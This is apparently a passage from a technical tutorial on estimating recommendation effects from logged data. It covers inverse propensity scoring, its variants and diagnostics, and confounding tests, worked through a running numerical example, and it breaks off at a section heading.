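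The method looks for days when visits to one product jump while direct visits to the products recommended beside it stay level. The steady direct traffic suggests interest in the recommended products has not changed, so any extra clicks on them are due to the recommendation. In an invented example, a page for gloves usually gets 100 visits a day, and 12 of the visitors click a recommended hat. After a television programme mentions the gloves, the page gets 600 visits and 27 clicks on the hat, while direct visits to the hat's page do not change.

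1. The extra clicks divided by the extra visits give the causal click rate, 15 / 500 = 3%.
2. At that rate, the usual 100 visits would produce 3 clicks.
3. The recommendation therefore caused at most 3 of the usual 12 clicks, or 25%.

Sharma and colleagues counted a jump when a product's visits reached at least five times each of its median, the previous day's total and the average of the previous week. The visits had to come from at least 10 different users, and the product needed regular traffic before and after the jump. They found 4,774 jumps for 4,126 products and kept the 4,314 jumps where direct visits to each recommended product had varied by no more than 30% of the size of the jump.

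The causal click rate was about 3%, and recommendations caused only about a quarter of the clicks on them. If the same share holds for all recommendation traffic, recommendations caused about 8% of visits. In a randomised experiment with 600,000 users of a Latin American shopping site in 2012, recommendations raised page views per user by 5–9%. The similar results are encouraging, although the sites and measures differ.

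The estimate assumes that direct visits reflect interest in a product. If the television programme makes viewers want hats too, but they click on the recommendation instead of searching, direct visits stay level and the method overestimates how many clicks the recommendation caused. Requiring steadier direct traffic is not a simple fix, because it also favours products whose recommendations attract less interest, which lowers the estimate. Sharma and colleagues regard 25% as an upper bound, partly because people would search harder if a site had no recommendations.

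Popular products and ebooks were over-represented, and visitors on the days of the jumps had somewhat stronger interests in the product's category than usual. Leaving out the weeks from mid-November to the end of December made no significant difference. Discounts did not seem to explain the jumps either, though the researchers could check past prices by hand for only 30 products.

A log can have selection bias even if the causal share is very small. The share on Amazon is low because the site recommends products that its visitors already want. This also makes recommended products look more popular in the log than they would be among all users.

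### Tests for unmeasured confounding

An analyst who has adjusted for every recorded feature still needs to know whether an unrecorded one affects both display and outcome. Randomised data can help here. Liu and Xie (2025), in *When Is Causal Inference Possible?*, propose a test that compares the effect of a treatment in a randomised trial with the effect in an observational dataset. The procedure is a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data:

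1. Draw a new dataset from the trial by picking its cases at random with replacement, and do the same for the observational data.
2. Estimate the effect in each and take the difference.
3. Repeat many times and find the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.
4. If the range excludes zero, reject the assumption that there is no unmeasured confounder.

In large samples, the test raises a false alarm about 5% of the time.

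In the earlier simulation, a system mostly showed a niche item to its fans. The item succeeded in 90% of its recorded displays, although only 50% of users liked it. If the alternative item appealed to 70% of both fans and other users, the niche item would lead by 20 points in the log but trail by 20 points in random displays. With 500 random displays of each item and a large log, the standard error of this 40-point discrepancy would be about 3 points, so the test would easily detect it.

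Liu and Xie consider it reasonable to assume that there is no unmeasured confounding if the test finds no significant difference. But that result is weak support for the assumption when randomised data are scarce, as they usually are. In the running example, a random sample of 10 users would have a standard error of about 16 points, so the test would usually miss the 24-point error in the log. Confounders can also offset one another. In the linear model that Liu and Xie analyse, the bias from a hidden factor is its effect on the outcome multiplied by how much it differs between treated and untreated cases. Two hidden factors with opposite biases can therefore leave the estimated average effect correct while the estimates for particular groups are wrong.

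A failed test has several possible explanations too. The trial may have enrolled different kinds of people, for whom the effect really is different. The analyst may also have left out a factor that is already in the log. Merkov and colleagues show that ordinary engineering choices, such as splitting a recommender into separate modules, can cause this kind of omission, so the log is worth checking before looking for new data.

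Some systems may supply the randomised benchmark without a separate trial. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes that systems that make random choices log an option they could have shown but did not, and how probable it was relative to the one they showed. Engineers can often reconstruct this information later, for example by rerunning the algorithm with its logged settings or by using the probabilities a generative model assigned to its words. The resulting estimates are correct even if unrecorded factors influenced both users' preferences and which two options were possible. An analyst could compare them with adjusted estimates from an ordinary log, using Liu and Xie's approach. Agreement would be evidence only about items the algorithm had some chance of showing.

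*Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) describes a test that uses only observational data from several environments, such as different hospitals or, for a recommender, different countries. The analyst fits two models in each environment, one for who receives the treatment and one for the outcome, and tests whether their parameters vary together across environments. The test assumes that the true processes determining treatment and outcome change independently. An unmeasured confounder distorts both models, so if it is more common in some environments than others, the parameters tend to vary together.

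The independence assumption is doubtful for many recommenders. If a platform adjusts its display rule in each country to suit local tastes, the two mechanisms change together and the test can fail without any hidden confounder. If a hidden confounder works the same way in every country, the test can pass however large the bias is.

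## Weighting with logged selection probabilities

If an operator knows the probability with which each case entered the log, it can correct the average by counting some cases more than others. Suppose that cases of one kind had one chance in ten of entering. Each one that did enter then stands for about ten such cases, including itself. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) applies this reasoning to every recorded outcome:

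estimate = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ / pᵢ

Here N is the total number of cases, recorded or not, and the sum runs over only the recorded ones. Case i has outcome yᵢ and propensity pᵢ. Survey statisticians have used this formula, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, since the 1950s.

In the running example, suppose that every user who sees the item gives an opinion, and that the system logged its own display probabilities, 0.9 for group A and 0.1 for group B. Each recorded member of group A then counts as 1.11 users and each recorded member of group B as 10:

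(360/0.9 + 10/0.1) / 1,000 = (400 + 100) / 1,000 = 50%

To prove that this works in general, let Oᵢ be 1 if case i entered the log and 0 if it did not. The estimate is then (1/N) × Σ Oᵢyᵢ/pᵢ, where the sum runs over all N cases. Only Oᵢ is random, and its average over many repetitions of the selection is pᵢ. The average of the estimate is therefore (1/N) × Σ pᵢyᵢ/pᵢ = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ, which is the true average. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased.

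The cancellation works only if every case has a nonzero propensity, a condition called full support, and the weights use the true propensities. The group figures of 0.9 and 0.1 are true propensities because, within each group, users who liked the item were as likely to enter the log as users who did not. Schnabel and colleagues point out that cases need not enter the log independently of one another. The proof still holds if a system shows ten items at once or never shows two particular items together.

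An unbiased estimator is right on average, but its estimate from any single log can still be wrong. If the log had by chance included 60 members of group B instead of 50, with 12 likes among them, the estimate would have been 52%.

### Evaluating a target policy

The same method can estimate how a new display rule would have performed. The rule that produced the log is the *logging policy*, π₀, and the new rule is the *target policy*, π. For a user with features x, each policy gives every possible action a (such as displaying a certain item) a probability, π₀(a|x) or π(a|x). With n logged displays and a reward r for each, such as 1 for a click and 0 for none, the estimate is

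estimate = (1/n) × Σ [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] × r

The proof is the same as before. The logging policy chooses action a with probability π₀(a|x), which cancels the denominator and leaves each action's reward weighted by π(a|x), as if the target policy had been running.

In the ZOZOTOWN log described earlier, a rule that picked uniformly among 80 items would show each with probability 1/80. If Thompson sampling had shown an item with probability 1/20, a click on it would count as a quarter of a click in the estimate for the uniform rule. Clicks on items that Thompson sampling showed with probability below 1/80 would count for more than one.

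In the running example, a rule that shows the item to 60% of each group would collect 360 × (0.6/0.9) + 10 × (0.6/0.1) = 300 likes. This is fewer than the 370 in the log, even though the rule would display the item 600 times instead of 500. A rule that shows the item to all of group A and none of group B has weights of 1/0.9 and 0. Its estimate is 400 likes from 500 displays, or 80%, and does not use the scarce ratings from group B.

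### An experiment with known propensities

The film experiment by Schnabel and colleagues shows how well IPS does when the propensities are exactly right. They started from 100,000 real ratings of 1,683 films by 944 users. They filled in the missing ratings with a prediction model, then adjusted the completed table so that low ratings were as common as among the randomly chosen songs in the Yahoo! study. This gave them about 1.6 million ratings that they could treat as true.

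They then hid most of the table. Four-star and five-star ratings were the most likely to stay visible, and each star below four cut that probability to a quarter, so a one-star rating was 1/64 as likely to stay visible as a five-star one. The visible ratings had roughly the same mix of stars as the real ratings.

The researchers scored five sets of predictions, each with a different deliberate flaw. They measured the average error in stars and the quality of recommendations based on the predictions. The quality score adds up the true ratings of each user's top 50 films, giving less weight to films lower on the list. The estimates are averages over 50 random choices of visible ratings.

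| Flaw in the predictions | True error | IPS | Naive | True quality | IPS | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some one-star ratings turned into fives | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.011 | 30.76 | 30.64 | 153.07 |
| Some four-star ratings turned into fives | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.173 | 52.00 | 51.98 | 313.48 |
| Each rating one star too low, and ones turned into fives | 2.579 | 2.581 | 1.168 | 12.90 | 13.00 | 1.38 |
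| Random noise, larger for low ratings | 1.306 | 1.304 | 0.912 | 24.59 | 24.55 | 54.87 |
| Only threes and fours predicted | 1.320 | 1.314 | 0.387 | 46.45 | 46.45 | 293.27 |

The naive quality estimates happen to rank the five correctly, but some are six times too high and one is nine times too low.

Schnabel and colleagues also varied how strongly visibility depended on the rating. IPS was more accurate than the naive estimate over nearly the whole range, often by orders of magnitude. When visibility did not depend on the rating, IPS was slightly worse, because the weights added noise and there was no bias to remove. Weighting also improved training. A standard model trained on the visible ratings predicted the full table better when each squared error was divided by the rating's propensity.

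In this experiment the propensity depended on the rating itself, so the data were missing not at random. IPS worked anyway because the proof does not restrict what the propensity depends on. In the running example, users who like the item enter the log with probability 0.74. An analyst who knew this would also get the right answer, 370/0.74 = 500 likes out of 1,000. But an operator cannot log a probability that depends on an opinion it has not yet seen, so logged probabilities cover only the display, not the user's response.

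### The price in variance

A few heavily weighted records can dominate the estimate. In the running example, half of the total weight rests on 50 people. The usual measure of this loss is the *effective sample size*, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If all weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of records. In the example, the 450 records from group A have weights of 1.11 and the 50 from group B have weights of 10. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 5,556, so the effective sample size of the 500 records is 1,000,000 / 5,556 = 180. A weighted average has roughly the same variance as an ordinary average of as many records as the effective sample size, as long as the weights and the outcomes are only weakly related (*Stable Asynchrony*, 2026).

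Weighting is still worthwhile, because without weights the same 500 ratings were about as informative as four ratings from randomly chosen users. But the effective sample size shrinks steeply as propensities fall. If the system had shown the item to only 1% of group B, the log would contain about five of its members, each with a weight of 100. The effective sample size would be about 20, and one more like from group B would raise the estimate by 10 points. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) warns that propensities near zero can put the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth.

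Large catalogues routinely cause this problem, because a system that spreads its displays over thousands of items must give most of them tiny probabilities. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, Saito and Joachims (2022) kept the size of a simulated log fixed and increased the number of possible actions from 10 to 5,000, and the mean squared error of IPS grew more than 300-fold.

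Sequences of decisions are harder still, because the weights for successive decisions multiply. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) used a stroke registry to evaluate a computer-generated treatment policy. The largest weight was about 10¹⁵, and the effective sample size was 94 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%. A common rule of thumb is that the effective sample size should be at least 10% of the actual sample. In the running example it is 36% (180 out of 500).

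### Self-normalisation and clipping

The proof implies that the weights should add up to N on average, but in a particular log they may not. In the log with 60 members of group B, the weights add up to 500 + 600 = 1,100, although there are only 1,000 users. IPS then estimates that 52% of users like the item and, by the same method, that 58% do not. *Self-normalised IPS* avoids such contradictions by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N:

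estimate = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1/pᵢ or, for a target policy, wᵢ = π/π₀

For this log it gives 520/1,100 = 47.3% likes and 52.7% dislikes. The method has a small bias that disappears as the log grows, and often has lower variance. In the film experiment, it reduced the spread of the estimates from 0.031 to 0.012 stars for predictions that were one star too low.

Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that a different adjustment is better in large logs. It subtracts a constant β, called a baseline, from every outcome before weighting, and adds it back afterwards:

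estimate = β + (1/N) × Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − β)

Any β chosen in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because the weights average 1 over all N cases when unrecorded cases count as zero. The best β is the covariance of w and wy divided by the variance of w, which is about 0.21 in the running example. Jeunen and Gupta prove that self-normalised IPS behaves like a baseline equal to the true answer (here 0.5) in large samples, and this is usually not the best value.

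The table compares the methods on the unlucky log with 60 members of group B. The standard errors treat the 1,000 users as a random draw from a larger population.

| | Like rate | Dislike rate | Standard error, likes | Standard error, dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 52.0% | 58.0% | 3.5 points | 6.2 points |
| Self-normalised IPS | 47.3% | 52.7% | 3.7 points | 3.7 points |
| IPS with the best baseline | 49.9% | 50.1% | 3.2 points | 3.2 points |

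Plain IPS is more accurate than self-normalised IPS for likes but much less accurate for dislikes, even though the two questions are equivalent. Using the baseline gives the most accurate estimates for both. In practice the analyst must estimate the baseline from the log, which brings back a small bias, and Jeunen and Gupta still consider self-normalisation a convenient default for very small logs. When the two policies are similar, all the weights are close to 1 and the choice of estimator hardly matters.

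*Clipping* limits the damage from extreme weights by capping them. With a cap of 5, the running example gives

(360 × 1.11 + 10 × 5) / 1,000 = 45%

The cap reduces the standard error from 3.5 points to 2.2 but introduces a bias of 5 points, so here it makes the estimate worse. With only 100 users, the cap would reduce the typical error of IPS, counting both bias and chance, from 10.9 points to 8.6. Clipping therefore helps most when the log is small or the weights are extreme. Schnabel and colleagues' formula for the error of a trained model similarly implies that overestimating small propensities may help.

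Capping can also make a diagnostic misleading. A cap of 5 raises the effective sample size from 180 to about 310, even though it moves the estimate away from the truth. Combining the two adjustments by dividing by the sum of the capped weights is no safer, and gives 450/750 = 60%.

All these formulas use the selection probability at the time of each choice. If the logging policy changed considerably over time, they can give different estimates. In data from an adaptive teaching system, *Counterfactual learning of new adaptive instructional policies using logged data* (2026) found that IPS underestimated the value of the final policy and self-normalised IPS overestimated it.

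### Cases the system never selects

Suppose now that the system never shows the item to group B. The log contains 450 ratings from group A, with 360 likes, and the IPS estimate is 360/0.9/1,000 = 40%. The 500 members of group B add nothing to the sum, as if none of them would like the item. Because the log doesn't show how many of them would, the true like rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

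*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the bias of IPS equals the expected reward from the actions that the target policy would choose but the logging policy never does. In the example, this bias is 0.5 × 20% = 10 points, and more data does not reduce it.

How much harm this does depends on which reward counts as zero. With clicks, IPS in effect counts the missing items as not clicked, which is cautious. With rewards from −1 to 0, it gives them the best possible reward. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with a good policy worth −0.1 and a bad one worth −0.7. If the bad policy puts 60% of its probability on actions that were never logged, all with a reward of −1, IPS also estimates its value at −0.1. An algorithm that trains on IPS estimates may then choose the bad policy, even with unlimited data.

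The effective sample size does not detect the missing support. All 450 weights in the log are equal, so it is 450 out of 450. The average weight is a better check. With full support it should be close to 1, and Sachdeva and colleagues prove that any shortfall equals, on average, the share of the target policy's choices that have no support. In the example, the weights add up to 500 for 1,000 users, so the average is 0.5, which correctly indicates that half of the target policy's choices have no support. The check needs only the logged propensities, but in a small log the average can fall short by chance, especially if some propensities are tiny.

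Self-normalisation conceals the problem by giving 400/500 = 80%, which is the correct rate for group A but not for the whole population. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) also describes how a training algorithm that maximises the self-normalised estimate can raise it just by moving probability away from the logged data, because this shrinks the sum of the weights in the denominator.

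Sachdeva and colleagues study three remedies for training a policy on such a log:

- *Restrict the actions.* The new policy may choose only actions that the logging policy could have chosen in the same situation. IPS is then unbiased, but the policy can never discover that a missing action was the best one. The system also has to work out the old policy's probabilities every time it makes a decision.
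- *Fill in the missing rewards.* The analyst either assumes the lowest possible reward for every missing action or predicts the rewards from the logged ones. The lowest reward is safe but may steer the policy away from good actions. A prediction is only as good as the model. In the example, assuming that group B resembles group A would give a like rate of 80% for everybody.
- *Restrict the policies.* The new policy may choose missing actions, but only up to a set share of the time, which the analyst monitors through the average weight. The share limits the possible bias, and the analyst has to decide how much is acceptable.

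They tested these remedies on logs made from an image-classification dataset and a credit-card fraud dataset, with different numbers of missing actions. Restricting the actions did poorly. Predicting the rewards usually beat assuming the worst. Restricting the policies did well on both datasets, as did doubly robust estimates, which combine weights with predicted rewards. They recommend restricting the policies because it was unaffected when they hid some features from the prediction model, while every method that relied on the model got worse.

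None of these remedies shows what group B thinks of the item. If the operator can still run the system, it can collect the missing outcomes directly. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proposes trying out only the actions that the log covers poorly and relying on the log for the rest. Its guarantees assume that each action's reward is a linear function of the user's features. In the running example, showing the item to 50 randomly chosen members of group B would restore full support.

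### Borrowing from similar cases

Many systems choose without any randomness, for example by sending a coupon to every customer whose score exceeds a threshold. Every propensity is then 0 or 1. For such systems, Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, extend Narita and Yata's comparison of cases near a threshold to evaluating a new policy with any number of actions:

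1. For each case in the log, draw random points close to its features and run the old algorithm on each. The share of points for which it picks an action is the case's approximate propensity for that action.
2. Keep the cases where two actions both have approximate propensities above zero. These are cases near a threshold and any cases where the algorithm really did randomise.
3. Among these cases, estimate by regression how much the outcome differs between the two actions, adjusting for the approximate propensity.
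4. Start from the average outcome in the log and add this difference, multiplied by the change in how often the new policy would choose the action.

Suppose a shop sends coupons to 30% of its customers, average spending across all customers is 20 dollars, and customers near the threshold for getting a coupon spend 5 dollars more if they get one. Sending coupons to 40% would then bring in an estimated 20 + 5 × 0.1 = 20.50 dollars per customer.

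The method assumes that average outcomes change smoothly with the features, with no jump at the threshold. To evaluate an arbitrary policy, it also assumes that the coupon has the same average effect on customers whatever their features. If the effect varies with the features, the estimated difference still holds for customers at the threshold, so the method remains useful for policies that move the threshold slightly. Narita and colleagues applied it to the online marketplace Mercari, which sent coupons by a rule without randomness. They predicted that sending coupons to more customers would raise revenue by more than the coupons cost. The method cannot help with group B in the running example, because group membership is a yes-or-no feature and nobody is close to the boundary.

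Saito and Joachims instead share information across actions. Their estimator, marginalised IPS, replaces the probability of each action with the probability of its category or another attribute, such as genre or price. For categories, the weight is the probability that the target policy shows something from that category, divided by the same probability for the logging policy.

Suppose a radio service has two jazz songs and one rock song.

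| | Logging policy | Target policy | Like rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz song 1 | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Jazz song 2 | 50% | 20% | 60% |
| Rock song | 50% | 40% | 30% |

The target policy's true like rate is 0.4 × 60% + 0.2 × 60% + 0.4 × 30% = 48%. IPS gives 24% because it has no data on the first song. Weighting by genre instead uses weights of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for jazz and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for rock, and the estimate is 0.5 × 1.2 × 60% + 0.5 × 0.8 × 30% = 48%.

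Weighting by category requires the logging policy to cover every category that the target policy uses for each kind of user, which is a weaker requirement than covering every action. It also requires the category to capture everything about an action that affects the reward. For example, if listeners liked the first jazz song only 20% of the time, the true rate would be 32%, but the estimate would still be 48%.

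That second assumption can't be checked from the log, which contains no plays of the first song. Saito and Joachims show that the bias from violating it is small if the categories nearly identify the individual actions, if actions within a category have similar rewards, or if the two policies are alike. Finer categories reduce the bias but bring back the large weights. Saito and Joachims therefore sometimes leave out part of the description, accepting some bias to lower the overall error.

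### Comparisons with live tests

A live test, or A/B test, randomly assigns users to policies and compares the results. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) checked log-based estimates against a test on live advertising traffic at Meta, in which the current ranking policy and five candidates each served a separate share of the traffic. They compared each policy's estimated click rate with its actual rate, and repeated this on 50 random subsamples of the data.

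The IPS estimates were off by 4.14% on average and identified the best of the five candidates only 24% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Estimates that also used an outcome model were off by about 2% and identified the best candidate in 38% to 44% of subsamples. Estimates that used only an outcome model were off by 12% to 14%, but two of the three versions identified the best candidate more often than IPS did (36% and 40%). This can happen because an error that affects all candidates equally doesn't change their order.

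These figures are not a clean test of IPS with logged propensities, because auctions, audience targeting and business rules also determine which advertisement appears. The system therefore has no propensities to log, and Malmir and colleagues estimated the weights by training a classifier to recognise which policy had produced a given display. The top two candidates were also very close, with an estimated gap of 0.15% on average, and their order reversed in 24 of the 50 subsamples. The researchers conclude that an operator should compare such candidates in a live test.

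Logged data can sometimes identify the better of two policies more reliably than an A/B test, even when it gives a noisier estimate of a policy's performance. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) simulated 10,000 A/B tests of two similar algorithms, of which B was truly better. Comparing the average results of the two groups picked the wrong algorithm in 27.49% of the trials. IPS, using only logged data from algorithm A, picked the wrong one in 9.05%, even though its estimate for B was noisier than the A/B test's.

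The variance of a difference explains this:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

In an A/B test the two groups contain different users, so the covariance between their errors is zero. IPS estimates both algorithms' performance from the same log. If that log contains unusually enthusiastic users, both estimates are too high, but the difference between them hardly changes. This advantage depends on the algorithms being similar. The result also comes from a simulation, where users' tastes do not shift between the old log and the test.

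Konishi and colleagues use the same principle to improve live tests. They estimate the difference in performance between A and B in two steps, first between A and an invented algorithm that lies between the two, then between that algorithm and B. At each step, they estimate the performance of both algorithms from the same data. On data from a video recommender, this method matched the error rate of existing methods with half as much test data. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) also uses weighting to make tests of similar policies more efficient, and still treats the A/B test as the gold standard.

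## Weighting with estimated selection probabilities

Logged probabilities cover what the system displays but not what users decide, such as whether to rate a song they have heard. Suppose the system in the running example shows the item to all 1,000 users, and 90% of group A and 10% of group B choose to rate it. The log again contains 500 ratings with 370 likes, but now the operator has to estimate the propensities of 0.9 and 0.1 from what users did. If the system also randomizes who sees the item, the operator can estimate the response probability among users who saw it and multiply that by the logged display probability.

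Schnabel and colleagues describe two ways to estimate selection probabilities. One uses recorded features to predict who enters the log, and the other uses a random sample to estimate how the chance of entering the log depends on the outcome.

### Predicting who enters the log

With only two groups, the operator can count. The membership list has 500 people in group A, 450 of them rated the item, and so the estimated propensity is 0.9. With many features there are too few cases of each kind to count, and analysts usually fit a logistic regression instead. The data have one row for every case, recorded or not, and the model predicts whether the log contains the outcome:

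p̂ = σ(w·x + β + γ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x holds the recorded features and w their coefficients. The offsets β and γ account for items that attract many ratings and users who give many, and σ turns any number into a probability. In the running example, the fitted model would have a constant of −2.2 and add 4.4 for members of group A, which gives selection probabilities of 0.1 for group B and 0.9 for group A.

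The regression can't use the outcome, because half the outcomes are missing. It therefore gives the same propensity to two users with the same features even if one likes the item and the other doesn't. These propensities are correct only if the data are missing at random (MAR).

A model that predicts too well is also a problem. With enough features, a flexible model can memorise which cases are in the log and give each of them a propensity of 1. Every weight is then 1, so the estimated like rate is 370/1,000 = 37%. Cross-fitting can reduce this risk by splitting the data into, say, five parts and computing the propensities for each part with a model fitted to the other four.

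### Working backwards from the outcome

The other method assumes that only the outcome affects whether a case is recorded. Bayes' rule then gives the propensity of a case with outcome r:

P(recorded | Y = r) = P(Y = r | recorded) × P(recorded) / P(Y = r)

Both factors in the numerator can be calculated from the log and the number of users. The denominator is the share of all cases with outcome r, which has to be estimated from a random sample. In the sample of 200 users described earlier, 100 liked the item, so the propensity is 0.74 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.74 for users who like the item and 0.26 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.26 for the others.

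Weighting the log with these propensities gives 370/0.74 = 500 likes, or 50%. The result always equals the like rate in the random sample, so the weighting doesn't improve on that sample. The method is useful when many items share the same propensities, because a few thousand random ratings are then enough to estimate one propensity for each star rating. An analyst can use those propensities to weight hundreds of thousands of logged ratings when training a model.

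But the weights can do harm if the assumption is wrong. In the running example, the group determines who rates the item, and the outcome is related to who rates only because tastes differ between the groups.

| | True like rate | In the log | Weighted by Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 80% | 58% |
| Group B | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| All users | 50% | 74% | 50% |

The weights correct the overall rate but distort the group rates, which were already accurate. A model trained on the weighted data would predict too few likes in both groups.

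### What wrong propensities cost

Schnabel and colleagues give a formula for the bias of inverse propensity scoring (IPS) when the analyst uses estimated propensities p̂ in place of the true ones p. The true average minus the average estimate is

(1/N) × Σ yᵢ × (1 − pᵢ / p̂ᵢ)

where the sum runs over all N cases. If the operator puts group B at 0.2 instead of 0.1, each of the 100 people in group B who like the item contributes 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The total is 50 out of 1,000, so the estimate is 5 points too low, at 45%. If the operator ignores the groups and gives everyone a propensity of 0.5, group A contributes 400 × (1 − 0.9/0.5) = −320 and group B contributes 100 × (1 − 0.1/0.5) = 80. The sum is −240, and the estimate is back at the naive 74%.

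Underestimating a propensity causes a larger error than overestimating it by the same factor. Halving group B's estimated propensity to 0.05 makes the estimate 10 points too high, twice the error from doubling it. Overestimating can lower the estimate by at most 10 points, because it can at most remove group B's likes from the total, but the error from underestimating has no such limit.

Overestimating a small propensity also reduces the error due to chance, as clipping does. Estimating group B's propensity as 0.2 has the same effect as the earlier cap of 5 on the weights. The table gives the typical error in points, from both bias and chance, when group A's propensity is correct.

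| Propensity used for group B | Average estimate | Typical error, 1,000 users | Typical error, 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60% | 11.9 | 22.5 |
| 0.10 (true) | 50% | 3.5 | 10.9 |
| 0.11 | 49% | 3.3 | 10.2 |
| 0.20 | 45% | 5.5 | 8.6 |

With 1,000 users, slightly overestimating the propensity works a little better than using its true value, while doubling it is clearly worse. With 100 users, chance matters more, and even doubling helps. Schnabel and colleagues' bound on the error of a trained model contains the same trade-off, since one term grows with the mismatch between p and p̂ and another grows as the estimated propensities shrink.

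Estimated propensities can work better than the true ones. In the unlucky log described earlier, 60 members of group B entered by chance instead of 50, and 12 of them liked the item. Weighting with the true propensity of 0.1 gave an estimate of 52%. The operator would instead estimate the propensity as 60/500 = 0.12, which corrects for the extra members. Then 12/0.12 is exactly 100 likes, and the estimate is 50%. Schnabel and colleagues saw this effect in their film simulation, where IPS sometimes measured a model's squared error more accurately with estimated propensities than with the known ones.

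In the same simulation, they made the estimated propensities worse by shrinking the random sample used for Bayes' rule. IPS was never less accurate than the naive estimate, and weighted training beat unweighted training even when the propensities were poor. This test was fairly gentle, though, because recording in the simulation depended only on the rating, as the method assumes. The only errors came from the small sample.

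Propensities can also be wrong because they ignore time. Suppose a user would give a film five stars in its first year and three in its second, and would submit a rating with probability 0.4 in the first year and 0.1 in the second. The average opinion is four stars. Using one propensity for both years gives all the ratings the same weight, so their average is (0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × 3) / 0.5 = 4.6. In *It Is Different When Items Are Older*, Huang, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2022) proved that fixed propensities leave a bias whenever selection and preferences both change. In the MovieLens film ratings, they found that items collect most of their ratings soon after publication and that the average rating varies with age. Models weighted with a separate propensity for each age predicted ratings better.

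### Checks on a fitted model

With correct propensities, the weights of the recorded cases should add up to about the number of all cases, 1,000 in the running example. If the operator estimates group B's propensity at 0.2, the sum is only 500 + 250 = 750. Chance alone would typically move the sum by about 70, so a shortfall of 250 strongly suggests that the propensities are wrong. The model that memorised the log also fails this check, because its weights add up to 500.

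Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Head Attention Uplift Network with Inverse Propensity Score under Unobserved Confounding*, train a neural network to predict who receives a treatment, such as an advertisement, and penalise it during training when the average weight differs from 1.

The sum can't detect every bad model. An operator who gives everyone a propensity of 0.5 gets 500/0.5 = 1,000, which is perfect, and an estimate of 74%, which is not. A stricter check compares the weighted features with the population. *Debiased Collaborative Filtering with Kernel-Based Causal Balancing* (2024) states the principle in general form. For any function φ of the features x,

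average of φ(x) / p over all cases, counting unrecorded cases as zero = average of φ(x) over all cases

If φ is always 1, this is the check on the sum of the weights. If φ is 1 for members of group A and 0 for everyone else, the check compares the weighted number of group A members with the number on the membership list. With a propensity of 0.5 for everyone, the weighted number is 450/0.5 = 900, but the list has 500 members.

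The equation should hold for every function, but an analyst can only test some of them. The 2024 paper warns that checking a few hand-picked ones, such as averages and squares, may not be enough. For example, a weighted log in which everyone is 40 has the same average age as a population that is half 20-year-olds and half 60-year-olds.

Mosaffa and Rafieian (2026), in *The Privacy–Utility Trade-Off of Location Tracking in Ad Personalization*, applied the balance check to 10.3 million ad impressions in mobile apps in a large Asian country. The advertising platform picks each ad at random, with probability proportional to the advertiser's bid times a quality score. Mosaffa and Rafieian still estimated the propensities from the data, using decision trees with five-part cross-fitting, in case the platform departed from its official rule. For each of the ten ads, they compared features such as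 province, app, time of day and phone brand before and after weighting. They measured each gap as a *standardised mean difference*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as acceptable. Weighting made the gaps much smaller.

A threshold of 0.2 is fairly loose. In the running example, group A's true share is 50%. A weighted log that gives group A 60% of the weight has a standardised difference of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and its like rate would be 56%, 6 points too high. An imbalance matters more when the feature predicts the outcome more strongly.

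### Why a model can pass and still be wrong

In the earlier example where the operator knows only whether each user has a phone or a computer, the fitted propensity is 0.5 for everyone. The weights add up to 1,000 and the weighted numbers of phone and computer users match the population exactly, but the estimate is still 74%.

Both checks pass because they involve only the recorded features. Among cases with features x, a fraction P(recorded | x) enters the log, and each of these has a weight of 1/P(recorded | x). The weights therefore average 1 for every x, whatever else influenced who was recorded. Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that the average is 1 for the propensities based on recorded features and also for the true ones, which depend on the hidden factor as well. The average therefore can't tell them apart. *PUID* restates a theorem that IPS can stay biased under hidden confounding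 even if the feature-based propensities are exactly right. (It responds by training against the worst propensities within a range.)

Factors that affect both selection and outcome are common. Li, Wang and Xu (2021) point out in *Be Causal* that friends influence both which films a person watches and how that person rates them. If the log doesn't record friendships, analysts can't separate these effects from taste.

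The 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues on hidden influences, mentioned earlier, illustrates the size of the problem with a simulation. They generated users' opinions of films and selected which to record, with a random component in both the opinions and the selection. When these components had a correlation of 0.6, training with fitted propensities reduced the squared error only from 3.61 to 3.41, while a method that modelled the correlation reduced it to 1.52.

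Mosaffa and Rafieian describe their balance results as support for their assumption of no unmeasured confounding. The design of the auction supports it better, because the chance of showing an ad depends only on bids, quality scores and targeting rules, all of which the researchers had. When users rather than an auction make the selection, this argument doesn't apply, and an analyst needs a random sample to find the error.

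### Tests on Yahoo! and Coat

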